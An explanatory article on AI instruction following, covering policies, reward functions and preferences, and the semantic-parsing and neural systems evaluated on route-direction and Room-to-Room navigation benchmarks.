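# Instruction following as a mapping from language to actions, and its limits in new contexts

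## What an instruction follower does, and what counts as a new context

Instruction following, in artificial intelligence, is the task of turning an utterance in ordinary language into actions that carry it out. Researchers have built systems that follow instructions of a sentence or two to click through the steps of a Windows help page, push blocks across a table or steer an agent through a simulated house. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses the simple example of booking a flight. A traveller looks at a few flights and tells a booking agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and the agent books it. The next week the traveller needs to make another trip, with different flights to choose from, but gives no instruction. The agent's success with the first booking does not alone show that it can pick the right flight now.

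### From an utterance to actions

An *instruction follower* is any system that maps an utterance and the current context to an action or a sequence of actions. An *utterance* is whatever the speaker says or types. An *action* is one thing the system can do next, such as clicking a button, closing a gripper or booking a particular flight. The *context* is the situation in which the system must act, meaning its surroundings or the set of available options, and a *state* is that situation at one moment. For a household robot, the context is the house, and one state is the robot standing in the hallway with a cup in its gripper. When there is only one decision to make, such as which flight to book, the context and the state are the same.

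Most such systems assign probabilities to actions rather than mapping each instruction to a single action. *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Branavan, Chen and colleagues) defines a *policy* as "a distribution over actions given instruction text and environment state". *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) writes it as π(a | u, s), the probability of action a given utterance u and state s. Given three flights and the sentence about JetBlue, a competent follower puts nearly all of its probability on booking the JetBlue flight.

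Most instructions take more than one action, and the policy runs again after each one. In the Windows setting of Branavan and colleagues, the state includes the objects visible on the screen, with properties such as label and location, and the commands are left-click, right-click, double-click and type-into. After a click changes the screen, the policy uses the new screen to choose the next command. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Langford and Artzi, 2017) uses a simulated table of 20 blocks, each of which can move one step north, south, east or west. These 80 moves and a STOP action make 81 possible actions. One task is to put the block marked Toyota just to the right of the block marked SRI. The example path takes 34 steps because the Toyota block has to go around other blocks that stand in the direct line. The full record of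 states and actions from the start to STOP is called a *trajectory*.

Robots of 2026 still fit the form π(a | u, s). A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) write such a model as a function of an observation, an instruction and a random seed. The observation replaces the state s because a camera shows only part of the scene, and the output a may be a short sequence of movements instead of a single one.

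### The decision process underneath

The usual mathematical setting for such problems is the Markov decision process, a model of choosing step by step when each choice changes what comes next. In the version that Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, use, it has six ingredients: the possible states, the possible actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each state and action, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the system got there. A trajectory earns the sum

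r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 collected ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The best policy is the one whose trajectories earn the most on average. (Fu and colleagues add a term that favours some randomness in the choice, which matters later, when the problem is to work backwards from behaviour to reward.)

Language comes from outside the six ingredients and mostly stands in for the reward. The speaker prefers some trajectories to others. The system has no direct access to those preferences, but the speaker's words are evidence about them.

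Booking a flight is a Markov decision process with a single step. The agent sees the options, picks one and collects the reward, and its choice doesn't affect which options appear in the next round. This one-step case is called a *contextual bandit*, after the slot machine. Sumers and colleagues favour it because it separates learning what somebody wants from planning how to get it. The agent has no sequence of actions to plan, so if it books the wrong flight, it has either misread the sentence or misjudged the traveller.

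Lin and colleagues describe the traveller's successive trips as a series of decision processes that share one reward function. This makes the substantive assumption that the traveller's tastes stay the same, even though the flights can change from round to round. If tastes changed too, nothing learned in one round would be useful in the next.

### Scoring a flight

A *reward function* scores outcomes or options by how much the speaker wants them. For flights, Lin and colleagues use a linear one, r(x) = θ·φ(x). Here x is a flight, φ(x) is a list of eight numbers describing it (its features), and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. Each weight gives how much the traveller cares about that feature and whether they want more or less of it. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results.

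Let the first feature be 1 for a JetBlue flight and 0 for any other, and let the second be the fare in hundreds of dollars. Suppose a thrifty traveller has the weights θ = (1, −0.5). A JetBlue flight at $300 has the features (1, 3) and scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A Delta flight at $200 has the features (0, 2) and scores −1. The JetBlue flight scores higher, so one would expect the traveller to say "I'd like the JetBlue flight". Only the order of the scores matters, so it makes no difference that they are negative, and doubling both weights would change no choice. The ratio of the weights sets the trade-off between airline and fare. Flying JetBlue adds one point and each $100 of fare subtracts half a point, so this traveller will pay up to $200 extra to fly JetBlue.

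The linear form cannot express a preference that depends on a combination, such as caring about the airline only on long flights, unless someone adds that combination as a separate feature. Sumers and colleagues also assume a linear form for the value of mushrooms, in which each colour or marking adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

### Goals and preferences

Reward functions can represent two different things. One is a *goal*, the outcome that a single command specifies. For example, the goal of "Move vase to living room", a command from the simulated houses of Fu and colleagues, is for the vase to end up in the living room. One can write this as a reward of 1 for any trajectory that ends with the vase there and 0 for every other trajectory. The command gives no guidance about what to do after that, such as where to put a lamp the next day.

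A *preference* is a lasting weighting of features that ranks options in many contexts. The thrifty traveller's weighting of (1, −0.5) is an example, since it lasts beyond the booking and applies to flights that did not exist when the traveller spoke. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) draws nearly the same distinction between a speaker's "general latent preferences", which it aims to learn, and rewards that belong to a particular command in its context.

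An instruction and a preference can apply to the same task. In an example from *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robots, the task is "put the mug on the table" and the user "prefers to protect table surfaces", so the robot should set the mug on a coaster. The goal stays the same, but the preference limits how the robot should reach it. Park and colleagues draw a similar-looking distinction between what to do ("put the carrot on the plate") and how to do it ("grasp the carrot by its green end"), but both of their categories are instructions rather than preferences. "Use the coaster" settles where the mug goes this time, while a preference for protecting the table also covers hot pans, wet glasses and other objects in later tasks. An instruction about how to do a task can therefore have the same content as a preference, but the preference applies for longer.

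Not every instruction states a goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) allows an instruction to specify actions, goal states or a desired policy. "Go three steps forward to the door" specifies both actions and a goal state. People also make mistakes, and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that their orders may not serve their own preferences well. An instruction follower in the strict sense carries out such orders anyway.

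### Three kinds of new context

The phrase "new context" covers at least three situations: new wording for a known task, new surroundings in which a known goal requires different actions, and new options that nobody has said anything about. These situations require such different abilities that a system's success in one is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

New wording is a new context only in a loose sense, since the table and the blocks stay the same. Misra and colleagues do use the word that way, however. Their "agent context" is everything the policy can use to choose an action, including the instruction. For the Toyota task they show five instructions, among them "Place Toyota block just to the right of The SRI Block" and "Toyota, right side of SRI". In the Windows help pages, Branavan and colleagues found at least six ways of telling the reader to click the internet options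 entry on the tools menu. If u and u′ are two wordings of one task, the system should respond to both in the same way, so π(a | u, s) and π(a | u′, s) should agree in every state.

Responding the same way to different wordings of an instruction can require more than knowing synonyms. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes to a robot's task by whether they alter the image the robot starts from, the instruction, or the behaviour an expert would show. A change to the instruction that leaves the expert's behaviour the same may be as slight as a dropped article. It may also replace "put carrot on plate" with "put the orange object on the plate", which requires the system to connect carrots with a colour. Or it may ask for something to clean up a mess with, which requires some grasp of what people use things for. In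 all these cases, the system can already make the right movements.

In new surroundings, the same instruction can require different actions. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with the command "go to the fruit bowl". A simple fruit-bowl detector attached to the agent's camera could test for success in any house, but the route differs from house to house, so a follower that has learned only one route will fail in a new one. The system has to find new actions for the same goal, either by planning or by having a policy general enough to produce the right steps in a house it has never seen. Step-by-step directions such as "Turn left, walk down the hallway, go through the door" supply the route but go wrong when the floor plan changes, whereas the name of the destination still applies. Fu and colleagues exclude step-by-step commands from their data because such commands remove the need for planning.

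A change much smaller than a new house can create a new context. In the taxonomy of Gao and colleagues, moving the carrot or raising the table is enough. An object may also be heavier than it looks and so require a different grip, even though the picture is the same. When new lighting or another tablecloth changes the picture but not the required movements, the system only has to recognise a familiar situation.

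A new command, such as "pick knife" for a system that has practised only "pick carrot", doesn't fit neatly under either heading, because the goal itself is new. It is still grouped with them here because the speaker has said what is wanted and the system has a new sentence to work from.

In the traveller's second week, the flight options are new but there is no new instruction. The function π(a | u, s) requires an utterance, so the system must rank the flights another way. The only goal it ever received was to book a particular flight, which is no longer available, so it needs the weights instead.

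Last week's booking does not reveal them either. A loyal traveller with θ = (3, −0.5) will pay up to $600 extra for JetBlue. Last week, this traveller and the thrifty one would both have asked for the $300 JetBlue flight in the same words and been content with the result. This week JetBlue costs $500 and Delta $200. For the thrifty traveller, JetBlue scores −1.5 and Delta −1, so Delta is right. For the loyal one, JetBlue scores 0.5 and Delta −1, so JetBlue is right. An agent that served both perfectly last week has no grounds for treating them differently now, and if it treats them alike, it will book the wrong flight for one of them.

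Only new options require a preference in this sense. Ordinary commands also leave details open, as with the mug and the coaster, and a person's preferences can help settle them. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) starts from the point that instructions are rarely complete and proposes to fill the gaps from what a person did before, with rules such as peeling apples before serving them. But a robot that knows nothing about its owner's tastes can still satisfy the command by putting the mug on the table. The detail left open is a small choice without instructions inside a larger task that has them, while with the new flights the whole task is a choice without instructions.

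Standard robot tests tend to leave out this case. Gao and colleagues define a task as a distribution of starting states, a language instruction and a test of success, so all 22 kinds of variation in their taxonomy include an instruction. Sumers and colleagues, who do study choices made after the speaker has stopped speaking, call an instruction a partial policy because it specifies actions for only some states.

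Lin and colleagues trace the limitation to how classic instruction followers treat language. They review systems from 2006 to 2020, some of which translate a sentence into a formal structure first, while others go straight to actions. They find that all of these systems interpret an utterance "solely in the context that elicited the utterance" and produce one particular sequence of actions from it. A classic system would use the sentence about JetBlue only to make that booking, without considering the traveller's weights. Lin and colleagues' own model also takes the traveller's choice of words as evidence about θ.

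## Translating an instruction into a formal plan

One long-standing way to build an instruction follower is to translate the sentence into a command in a small formal language, then carry out that command in the surroundings. Researchers call the translation step *semantic parsing*. Translating this way should make the command less dependent on particular surroundings. For example, a formal command to follow the blue path to the chair doesn't specify the number of steps, so it should work in any building with a blue path and a chair.

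### A corpus of route instructions

Much of the evidence on this approach comes from one collection of route directions, which *Walk the Talk* (MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers, 2006) described along with MARCO, a software agent that follows them. Six people explored three virtual buildings on a desktop computer until they could find their way around. They then typed directions between pairs of named places from memory, without having seen a floor plan. Each building had forty locations. The seven long corridors each had different flooring, the shorter ones had plain cement, and some intersections had objects such as chairs and easels.

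The six writers produced 786 texts. Six people from another group of 36 tried to follow each text and rated its quality from 1 to 6.

The wording of instructions varies a great deal, even for the same route. *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations* (Chen and Mooney, 2011) includes five descriptions of one short route. One counts steps ("walk forward once. turn left. walk forward twice"). Another uses a picture on the wall as a landmark ("foward [sic] to the fish. first left."). A third describes only the dead end where the route finishes.

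### One instruction, stage by stage

MacMahon and colleagues illustrate MARCO's first stages with the instruction "turn to face the green hallway". A parser first groups the words around their verbs. "Turn" is the main verb, and "to face the green hallway" is a purpose phrase with its own verb, "face". Inside that phrase, "hallway" names a path and "green" describes its appearance.

A second module strips away word order, punctuation, word endings and variant spellings. It replaces each remaining word with a numbered sense from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, so that "hallway" becomes the first noun sense of "hall". The result is a nested table with an entry for turning, which contains an entry for the purpose.

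A third module converts the table into what MacMahon and colleagues call a *compound action specification*, which pairs an action with the conditions that govern it:

Turn(until=(object=Path, appear=Green, side=Front, dist=0:))

This means the agent keeps turning until a green path is in front of it, at any distance, including zero. The plan doesn't specify the direction or number of turns because the writer gave neither. Turn is one of four basic actions. The others are Travel, which moves the agent along a path; Verify, which checks a view against a description; and Declare-goal, which ends the route.

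MARCO then matches the description to the map. The simulator, rather than a camera, supplies each view as a list of symbols, such as Cement, Easel, Wood and Butterfly (a wall picture). A green path fits the description if it runs forward from the agent's feet or crosses the current corridor further ahead. MARCO's executor alternates between turning and checking for either case, and stops at the first match.

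A typical text contains about five such specifications. After the last one, MARCO signals that it has arrived, and the experimenters compare its position with the writer's intended destination. Its final orientation doesn't matter for a whole route. When Chen and Mooney later scored sentences one at a time, they also required the right orientation, because a sentence like this one changes only the orientation.

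### The steps that writers leave out

The instruction "Take the blue path to the chair" mentions one action. MARCO translates it into a Travel action with two conditions, one for the path and one for where to stop. MARCO's general knowledge about Travel also requires the path to lie directly in front of the agent before it sets off, and the chair to be visible ahead. If either requirement is not met, the executor plans extra actions to meet it.

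The number of extra actions MARCO needs depends on where it is standing. If the blue path runs forward, MARCO only has to travel. If the path is off to one side, MARCO turns first. If the path runs both ways and the chair is out of sight, MARCO looks one way and, if necessary, turns around. In the hardest of the six situations MacMahon and colleagues work through, MARCO can see neither the chair nor the blue path at first. It may then need six actions, and the writer of the instruction mentioned only the last.

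The grammar of an instruction partly indicates some of these hidden steps. "At the corner, turn left" contains no command to walk to the corner, but MARCO treats "at the corner" as a condition that it may have to meet by travelling there.

To measure how much these inferences matter, MacMahon and colleagues disabled them. They used 682 of the 786 texts, leaving out blank, duplicate and practice ones. People reached the destination on 69% of the trials and the full MARCO on 61%. MARCO's score fell to 42% without inferred travel, to 32% without inferred turns, and to 28% when it executed only the actions that the writers had explicitly stated. Removing both kinds of inference lowered the score by 33 points, less than the 48-point sum of the separate losses, so many routes must need both inferred travel and inferred turns.

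More than half of MARCO's successes therefore depended on actions that nobody had written down. Without them, MARCO drops from 84% to 46% even on texts rated above 5, where it otherwise almost matches people (85%). On the worst texts, those rated 2.5 or lower, it drops from 16% to 1%. Good directions leave out steps that the reader can work out by looking around. The writers also could not have avoided some omissions, because MARCO followed each text four times, starting in each of the four directions, and no fixed "turn left" could have suited all four starts. The 28% partly reflects that set-up, so the size of the drop would differ for other tasks.

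MARCO can fill in all of these omissions from geometry alone, without information about the writer, because anyone who travels along a corridor must first stand in it and face the right way.

The 61% figure also somewhat overstates MARCO's ability. MARCO worked from hand-checked parses, and Chen and Mooney report that its builders had tuned it on the same data. When Chen and Mooney ran the full system, including the parser, on 706 of the texts, it completed 55.7%.

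### Learning the translation from observed walks

MARCO's translation rules took expert labour and fit only buildings like these three. Chen and Mooney wanted a program to learn the translation with no prior knowledge of English. Each of their training examples consists of a sentence, the walk people took after reading it, and a description of the surroundings. To make these examples, they cut the texts into 3,236 sentences and matched each to its part of the walk. They threw out nearly 300 others that matched no action, mostly of the form "This is position 4".

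The examples contain no formal plans, and several plans can fit the same walk. Suppose somebody reads "go to the sofa" and takes two steps, ending at a sofa with a blue corridor on the left. The plan could be to take two steps, to walk to the sofa, or to walk until a blue corridor opens on the left. All three produce the same walk in this building, but only the plan that mentions the sofa works in a building where the sofa is four steps away.

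Chen and Mooney compare three ways of guessing the plan. A *basic plan* records only the moves, here two steps forward. A *landmarks plan* adds a check after each move for everything in view, including the sofa, the blue corridor and whatever hangs on the wall. A *refined plan* keeps only the parts of the landmarks plan that words in the sentence seem to refer to.

Refinement requires a lexicon that pairs words with fragments of plans. For each word or two-word phrase w, the program collects all the plans whose sentences contain w and looks for fragments g that they share. It scores each pair by

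Score(w, g) = p(g | w) − p(g | ¬w)

where p(g | w) is the share of sentences with w whose plan contains g, and p(g | ¬w) is the same share among sentences without w. Suppose a check for a sofa appears in 90% of the plans for sentences containing "sofa" and in 15% of the rest. The pair scores 0.75. A forward move might appear in 80% and 70%, which gives only 0.10. Chen and Mooney keep pairs above 0.4, so "sofa" becomes linked to sofas and not to walking. The subtracted term lowers the score of anything that turns up in most plans whatever the wording. Chen and Mooney leave out the reverse measure, the share of plans with a sofa whose sentences lack the word "sofa", because people often skip an object or call it something else.

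The program then deletes from each landmarks plan anything that doesn't correspond to a word in the sentence. Compared against plans that people wrote by hand, these refined plans were clearly the best of the three types. About 79% of their content was correct, and they included 78% of the content they should have. Basic plans were accurate but left out nearly half of the right content, while landmarks plans included most of it but added a lot of irrelevant detail.

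Chen and Mooney trained KRISP, an existing program, on sentences paired with guessed plans. KRISP learns which grammar rules of the formal language fit which stretches of a sentence, and MARCO's executor carries out the plans that KRISP produces. Chen and Mooney trained the system on two of the buildings and tested it on the third. They did this with each building as the test building and averaged the results.

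With refined plans, the system carried out 54.4% of single sentences correctly but only 16.2% of whole routes. A route has about five sentences, so if errors were independent, the system would complete about 5% of routes. It did better partly because the whole-route test ignores orientation, and partly because the executor can use landmarks to recover from small mistakes. Basic plans did slightly better on single sentences (57.0%) but slightly worse on routes (14.0%), where there are more mistakes to recover from.

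The landmarks plans succeeded on only 22.0% of sentences and 2.7% of routes. A baseline that ignored the words reached half that score on sentences and nearly the same score on routes. Yet every landmarks plan leads to the right place when executed on the walk it came from. Chen and Mooney conclude that reaching the correct destination does not show that a plan is a good one. A plan can work in one building and still be based on a misreading of the sentence, and the error shows up only when the surroundings change.

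### Parsing and execution together

In that system, the parser chooses a plan before the plan has been tested in the building. Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, combine parsing and execution, so the result of trying out an interpretation helps determine which one the agent adopts.

Their parser uses a combinatory categorial grammar. In such a grammar, every word has a category, which fixes how it may combine with its neighbours, and a piece of logical meaning. Combining the words of a sentence also assembles the meaning of the whole. For "move forward twice to the chair" the result is

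λa. move(a) ∧ dir(a, forward) ∧ len(a, 2) ∧ to(a, ιx.chair(x))

The symbol λa introduces a set of possible action sequences a, and ∧ means "and". The formula picks out the sequences that are moves, go forward, have length two and end at the chair. ι marks "the" chair, a single object that the program must find on the map. If several chairs are in view, the program ranks them by how close they are and whether they are in front of the agent.

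A word's meaning can also depend on the map. Writers in this corpus sometimes called a sofa or a barstool a chair, so the lexicon holds several entries for "chair". The program tests them from the agent's current position and rejects any that lead to an impossible command. If there is only a sofa at the third intersection, the program interprets "the chair in the third intersection" as the sofa. The agent may also insert up to two unstated action sequences before each stated one, an approach similar to MARCO's. When several sequences still fit, as with a bare "go forward", it chooses the shortest.

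Artzi and Zettlemoyer labelled just 12 of the texts by hand, which gave 141 initial lexicon entries. The program then learns from a check that returns 1 when an action sequence is right and 0 otherwise. It proposes new entries for the words in a sentence, executes the resulting readings, and keeps the entries that appear in the best reading that passes the check. One version of the check compares the whole walk with the one people took. A weaker version compares only the final position and orientation, and training with it is almost as accurate.

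Like Chen and Mooney, Artzi and Zettlemoyer trained on two of the three buildings and tested on the third, holding out each building in turn. The table gives the percentage of correct executions on the original corpus, with each learned system tested on a building that was not used to train it.

| System | Single sentences | Whole routes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that ignores the words | 11.1 | 2.2 |
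| Chen and Mooney, refined plans | 54.4 | 16.2 |
| Chen and Mooney's parser, trained on hand-written plans | 58.3 | 26.2 |
| Artzi and Zettlemoyer, checked on the whole walk | 65.3 | 31.9 |
| Artzi and Zettlemoyer, checked on the final state | 64.3 | 30.9 |
| MARCO, built and tuned by hand | 77.9 | 55.7 |
| People | not measured | 69.6 |

Artzi and Zettlemoyer also made a cleaned version of the corpus without the uninterpretable instructions and faulty walks, and their program scored 78.6% and 58.1% on it. They attribute the improvement to the cleaner data. But they held out a random sample of texts instead of a building, so the program had already practised in the buildings where it was tested. The higher figures are therefore weaker evidence of how it performs in new surroundings than the 65.3% and 31.9%.

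They repeated something close to MacMahon's experiment on the training part of the cleaned corpus. When the system did not add actions that the instructions left unstated, success on whole routes fell from 59% to 38%. When execution no longer influenced parsing, it fell to 31%.

Artzi and Zettlemoyer also wrote out the correct formulas for 105 test sentences. The parser found exactly the right formula for 51% of them, but it executed 78.6% of test sentences correctly, so some of the correct walks must have come from formulas that were at least partly wrong. They attribute this to the complexity of the formulas and to redundancy in the instructions, which often give the reader more than one way to find the place.

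### Probabilities instead of a single plan

Outside such a simple simulation, a robot can rarely be certain which object a phrase refers to. In *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, Tellex, Kollar and colleagues handle this uncertainty for a simulated forklift by giving each phrase a probability of matching something in the world. For "Put the pallet on the truck", the model looks for an action γ₁, an object γ₂ for "the pallet", a place γ₃ for "on the truck" and an object γ₄ for "the truck". It multiplies the probabilities that γ₂ is a pallet, that γ₄ is a truck, that γ₃ is on γ₄, and that γ₁ puts γ₂ at γ₃. The robot carries out the combination with the highest product its search finds. Because the factor for "on" depends on the positions of things and not on the word "truck", the model can reuse it in new commands. Crowd workers watched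 videos of the results and judged 47% of the commands correctly executed when the model used hand-made parses. For the 30 commands with the highest probabilities, the figure was 63% with hand-made parses and 54% with automatic ones, so the probabilities give some indication of when the robot is likely to be wrong.

### What carries over to a new building

Known commands carry over to new layouts, within limits. Apart from the MacMahon corpus, the clearest test is *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands to a Robot Control System*, in which Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues translate directions into a small programming language for robots. "Go to the third junction and take a right" becomes a loop that runs three times and then a right turn. The program contains no coordinates, so a robot can run it while still exploring the building. In simulation, on a map not used in training, the robot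 followed 66.3% of short routes and 48.9% of longer ones. Matuszek and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the robot reached the right place by the wrong path.

They tested on sentences from people whose writing they had kept out of training, and the results varied widely from one group of people to another. They think one person's unusual phrasing was a likely cause. The MacMahon corpus is less demanding in this respect because six people wrote all of it. Its three buildings also contain the same floors, pictures and furniture in different arrangements, so training on two and testing on the third is a fair test of a new layout but gives no evidence about new kinds of object.

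Words missing from the training data are a harder problem. *Approaching the Symbol Grounding Problem with Probabilistic Graphical Models*, an overview by Tellex, Kollar and colleagues of the forklift project and related work, gives the example of a pallet standing apart from the rest, which somebody called "the lonely pallet". The training data did not include "lonely", so the system could not use the one word that identified the object. MARCO has a partial remedy. For an unknown word such as "futon", it climbs the WordNet hierarchy until it reaches a known concept, in this case a couch. This works if the formal language already contains a concept that is close enough.

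A model can learn different meanings for the same word from different data sets. Tellex and colleagues trained the same model on three collections, and it learned three different meanings of "to". The meaning learned from route directions tended to make the robot go past the landmark. The researchers suspect that longer phrases such as "walk to the end of the hall and turn left" caused this.

Other requests have no translation at all. The complete vocabulary of Matuszek and colleagues' language covers rooms, hallways, junctions, turns, loops, counting and a little logic. It has no term for a chair, so "go to the chair" cannot become a program, however much training the parser gets. MacMahon and colleagues acknowledge that real directions include "open the door" and "take the elevator to the 2nd floor", and none of MARCO's four actions does either. The forklift model cannot represent "Don't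 pick up the pallet". In each case a person has to extend the formal language before any learning can help. (Neural models trained on the MacMahon corpus do without a hand-designed language of this kind.)

### The missing reason

The formal plan also leaves out the person's reason for wanting the route, and a larger vocabulary of places and movements would not supply it. In MARCO's table for "turn to face the green hallway", PURPOSE is a grammatical label. The entry under it contains only the facing of the hallway, not the reason for facing it, and MARCO converts this entry into the condition for when to stop turning. When MacMahon and colleagues write about inferring the director's intentions, they mean what to do and where to go.

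Suppose two visitors both ask a robot guide to take the blue path to the chair. One wants the shortest way to a seat, and the other uses a wheelchair and finds the blue floor the smoothest. Because they use the same words, their formal plans are identical, as they were for the thrifty and the loyal traveller who both asked for the JetBlue flight. Then they visit a building that has several chairs and no blue floor. If the guide reuses the plan with MARCO's executor, it will wander the corridors looking for a blue path, because MARCO keeps searching when nothing in view matches the description. The first visitor would rather go straight to the nearest chair, and the second would accept a longer route over smooth flooring.

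MARCO uses geometry to infer a missing turn from the action and the map, but it cannot fill this gap the same way because both are the same for these two visitors. Adding a "smooth floor" field to the plan would help the second visitor only if the guide could find out that smoothness was the reason and then compare new routes by it. That comparison requires a reward function, and none of these systems learns one for the person giving the directions.

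## Learning actions directly from instructions and examples

The second way to build an instruction follower skips the formal plan and trains one model, π(a | u, s), on examples of instructions and the actions that carried them out. The system can learn to follow "go to the chair" without anyone adding a term for "chair" to a command language. But the examples replace the designer's grammar, so the system's behaviour in a new building depends on what it happened to learn from them.

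### Copying demonstrated actions

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. A demonstration is an utterance u together with the states and actions of somebody who carried it out. The training program adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the model, to make this loss small:

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | u, sₜ)

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so a small loss means the policy gives high probability to the whole demonstrated sequence.

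Suppose the utterance is "go forward to the sofa", and at the first step the policy gives probability 0.5 to going forward, 0.2 to turning left, 0.1 to turning right and 0.2 to stopping. The demonstrator went forward, so this step adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the loss. Most policies compute their probabilities with *softmax*, which exponentiates a score for each action and divides by the total. With softmax, the loss falls fastest if the score for "forward" rises in proportion to 1 − 0.5 and every other score falls in proportion to its own probability. If the scores move by those amounts, "forward" rises to 0.66, "left" and "stop" fall to 0.13 each, and "right" falls to 0.07, which reduces the loss for the step to 0.41. The policy uses the same parameters for every sentence and state, so this update also changes what it does for other sentences and states.

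The loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated action, not on how good the alternatives were. If two equally short corridors lead to the sofa, choosing the one the demonstrator didn't take counts as a mistake.

Small mistakes also add up once the policy acts by itself. A policy that chooses the right action 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error in only about 36% of attempts. After an error, it may reach a state that no demonstration covered, so it has no example of how to recover. A common remedy, DAgger, lets the policy act during training and labels each state it reaches with the correct action.

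### Learning from a success signal

Demonstrations cost labour, because somebody has to record the right action at every step. In 2009 Branavan and colleagues showed that a program could learn to follow Windows help pages largely without them. Their program tries out an interpretation on a copy of Windows 2000, computes a reward r for the attempt, and updates the policy's parameters w:

w ← w + r · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | u, sₜ)

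The symbol ∇ stands for the direction to move the parameters to make action aₜ more likely. Behaviour cloning uses the same sum, but with actions from a demonstrator instead of the policy itself. A positive reward makes all the actions in the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning are closely related when the reward is 1 for an attempt that matches a demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The expected reward then equals the probability of the demonstrated sequence, and behaviour cloning maximises the logarithm of that probability. Other success signals give the learner less information, because they score an attempt without identifying the correct action.

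Branavan and colleagues found it too hard to check whether the computer problem had gone away, so they used a rougher reward signal. If no word in a sentence matches anything on the screen, the program must have misread an earlier sentence, and the attempt earns −1. Otherwise the reward is positive, increasing with the share of words the program has used for commands and decreasing with the number of actions.

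With this signal alone, the program chose 64.7% of actions correctly on 40 test documents and completed 37.5% of the documents without an error. Fully annotating the 70 training documents raised these figures to 75.6% and 52.5%. Annotating only 20 of them achieved most of that gain, with 72.3% and 47.5%. A simple rule of left-clicking the first object named in each sentence got 28.7% of actions right.

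Branavan and colleagues also trained a program to play a puzzle game in which the player clears a grid of squares with the help of a written tutorial. The reward depended on solving the puzzle, and the program solved 45.3% of the test puzzles. A version with no access to the words still solved 34%, because every puzzle has the same goal, an empty grid. Rewarding success can therefore produce a policy that works fairly well but makes little use of its instructions.

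In both domains, the reward depends on the task, not on any particular user. It is used to train the policy, and only the policy remains after training.

### A neural network on the MacMahon corpus

In *Listen, Attend, and Walk*, Mei, Bansal and Walter (2015) used behaviour cloning to train a three-part network on the route instructions that MacMahon and colleagues had collected.

The *encoder* is a recurrent network, which processes the words one at a time and passes information from each word to the next. It runs through the sentence forwards and backwards and produces a list of numbers hⱼ for each word j. This list depends on the words on both sides, so "right" gets a different list in "turn right before the chair" than in "turn right after the chair".

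The *aligner* picks out the words that matter for the current step, an operation now known as attention. At step t it computes a score βₜⱼ for every word from the word itself, its hⱼ and the network's memory of the steps so far. Softmax turns the scores into weights:

αₜⱼ = exp(βₜⱼ) / Σₖ exp(βₜₖ)

Suppose the words "forward", "to" and "easel" have scores of 2, 0 and 1, which give them weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The aligner multiplies each word's numbers by its weight and adds the results to get zₜ, a summary of the sentence that consists mostly of "forward". At the next step the scores can change, and "easel" may get the largest weight.

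The *decoder*, a second recurrent network, combines zₜ with its memory and the current state, and returns a probability for each action. The state lists the floor patterns, pictures and objects in view ahead, to the left and to the right. The decoder repeats this calculation until it produces the stop action.

Mei and colleagues used no parser, starting lexicon or hand-written plans, and trained on only about 2,000 sentences. They trained on two buildings and tested on the third, as Chen and Mooney had done. The network carried out 70.0% of single sentences correctly, compared with 65.3% for Artzi and Zettlemoyer's parser, but it completed only 26.1% of whole routes, compared with the parser's 31.9%. Many of its failures were near misses. It finished within one location of the goal on 42.9% of routes and within three on 72.1%.

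Removing the encoder lowered the score by 8 points on single sentences and 9 on routes. Replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones lowered it by only 2 points on single sentences and 1 on routes. For instructions this short, representing each word together with its neighbours apparently matters more than picking out the right word at each step.

### Photographs of real buildings

The buildings in that corpus share the same few objects, and the network received them as symbols. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) replaced the symbols with photographs. Its benchmark, Room-to-Room, uses panoramic scans of 90 real buildings, mostly homes but also offices, hotels and churches. Over 400 crowd workers wrote 21,567 instructions, averaging 29 words each. One instruction ends "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall."

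The agent moves between fixed camera positions about 2 metres apart. It succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal, whatever route it takes.

Anderson and colleagues used the same kind of encoder, attention and decoder. They took the image-processing part from an existing network trained to classify photographs, but the program had to learn word meanings from the instructions alone. It ignored words that occurred fewer than five times, which left about 1,200 of the 3,100 words in the data.

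An agent trained by pure behaviour cloning succeeded on 27.1% of new routes in its training buildings and 19.6% of routes in new buildings. Success rose to 38.6% and 21.8% when the agent chose its own steps during training and learned the shortest way to the goal from wherever it ended up. An agent that walked in a random direction succeeded about 16% of the time in both settings, so the trained agent was about 23 points better than random in familiar buildings and less than 6 points better in new ones. On a test set of 18 other buildings, the trained agent scored 20.4% and people scored 86.4%.

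The agent kept improving in the training buildings after its success in new ones had levelled off. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the links it had learned between words and images were specific to the training buildings.

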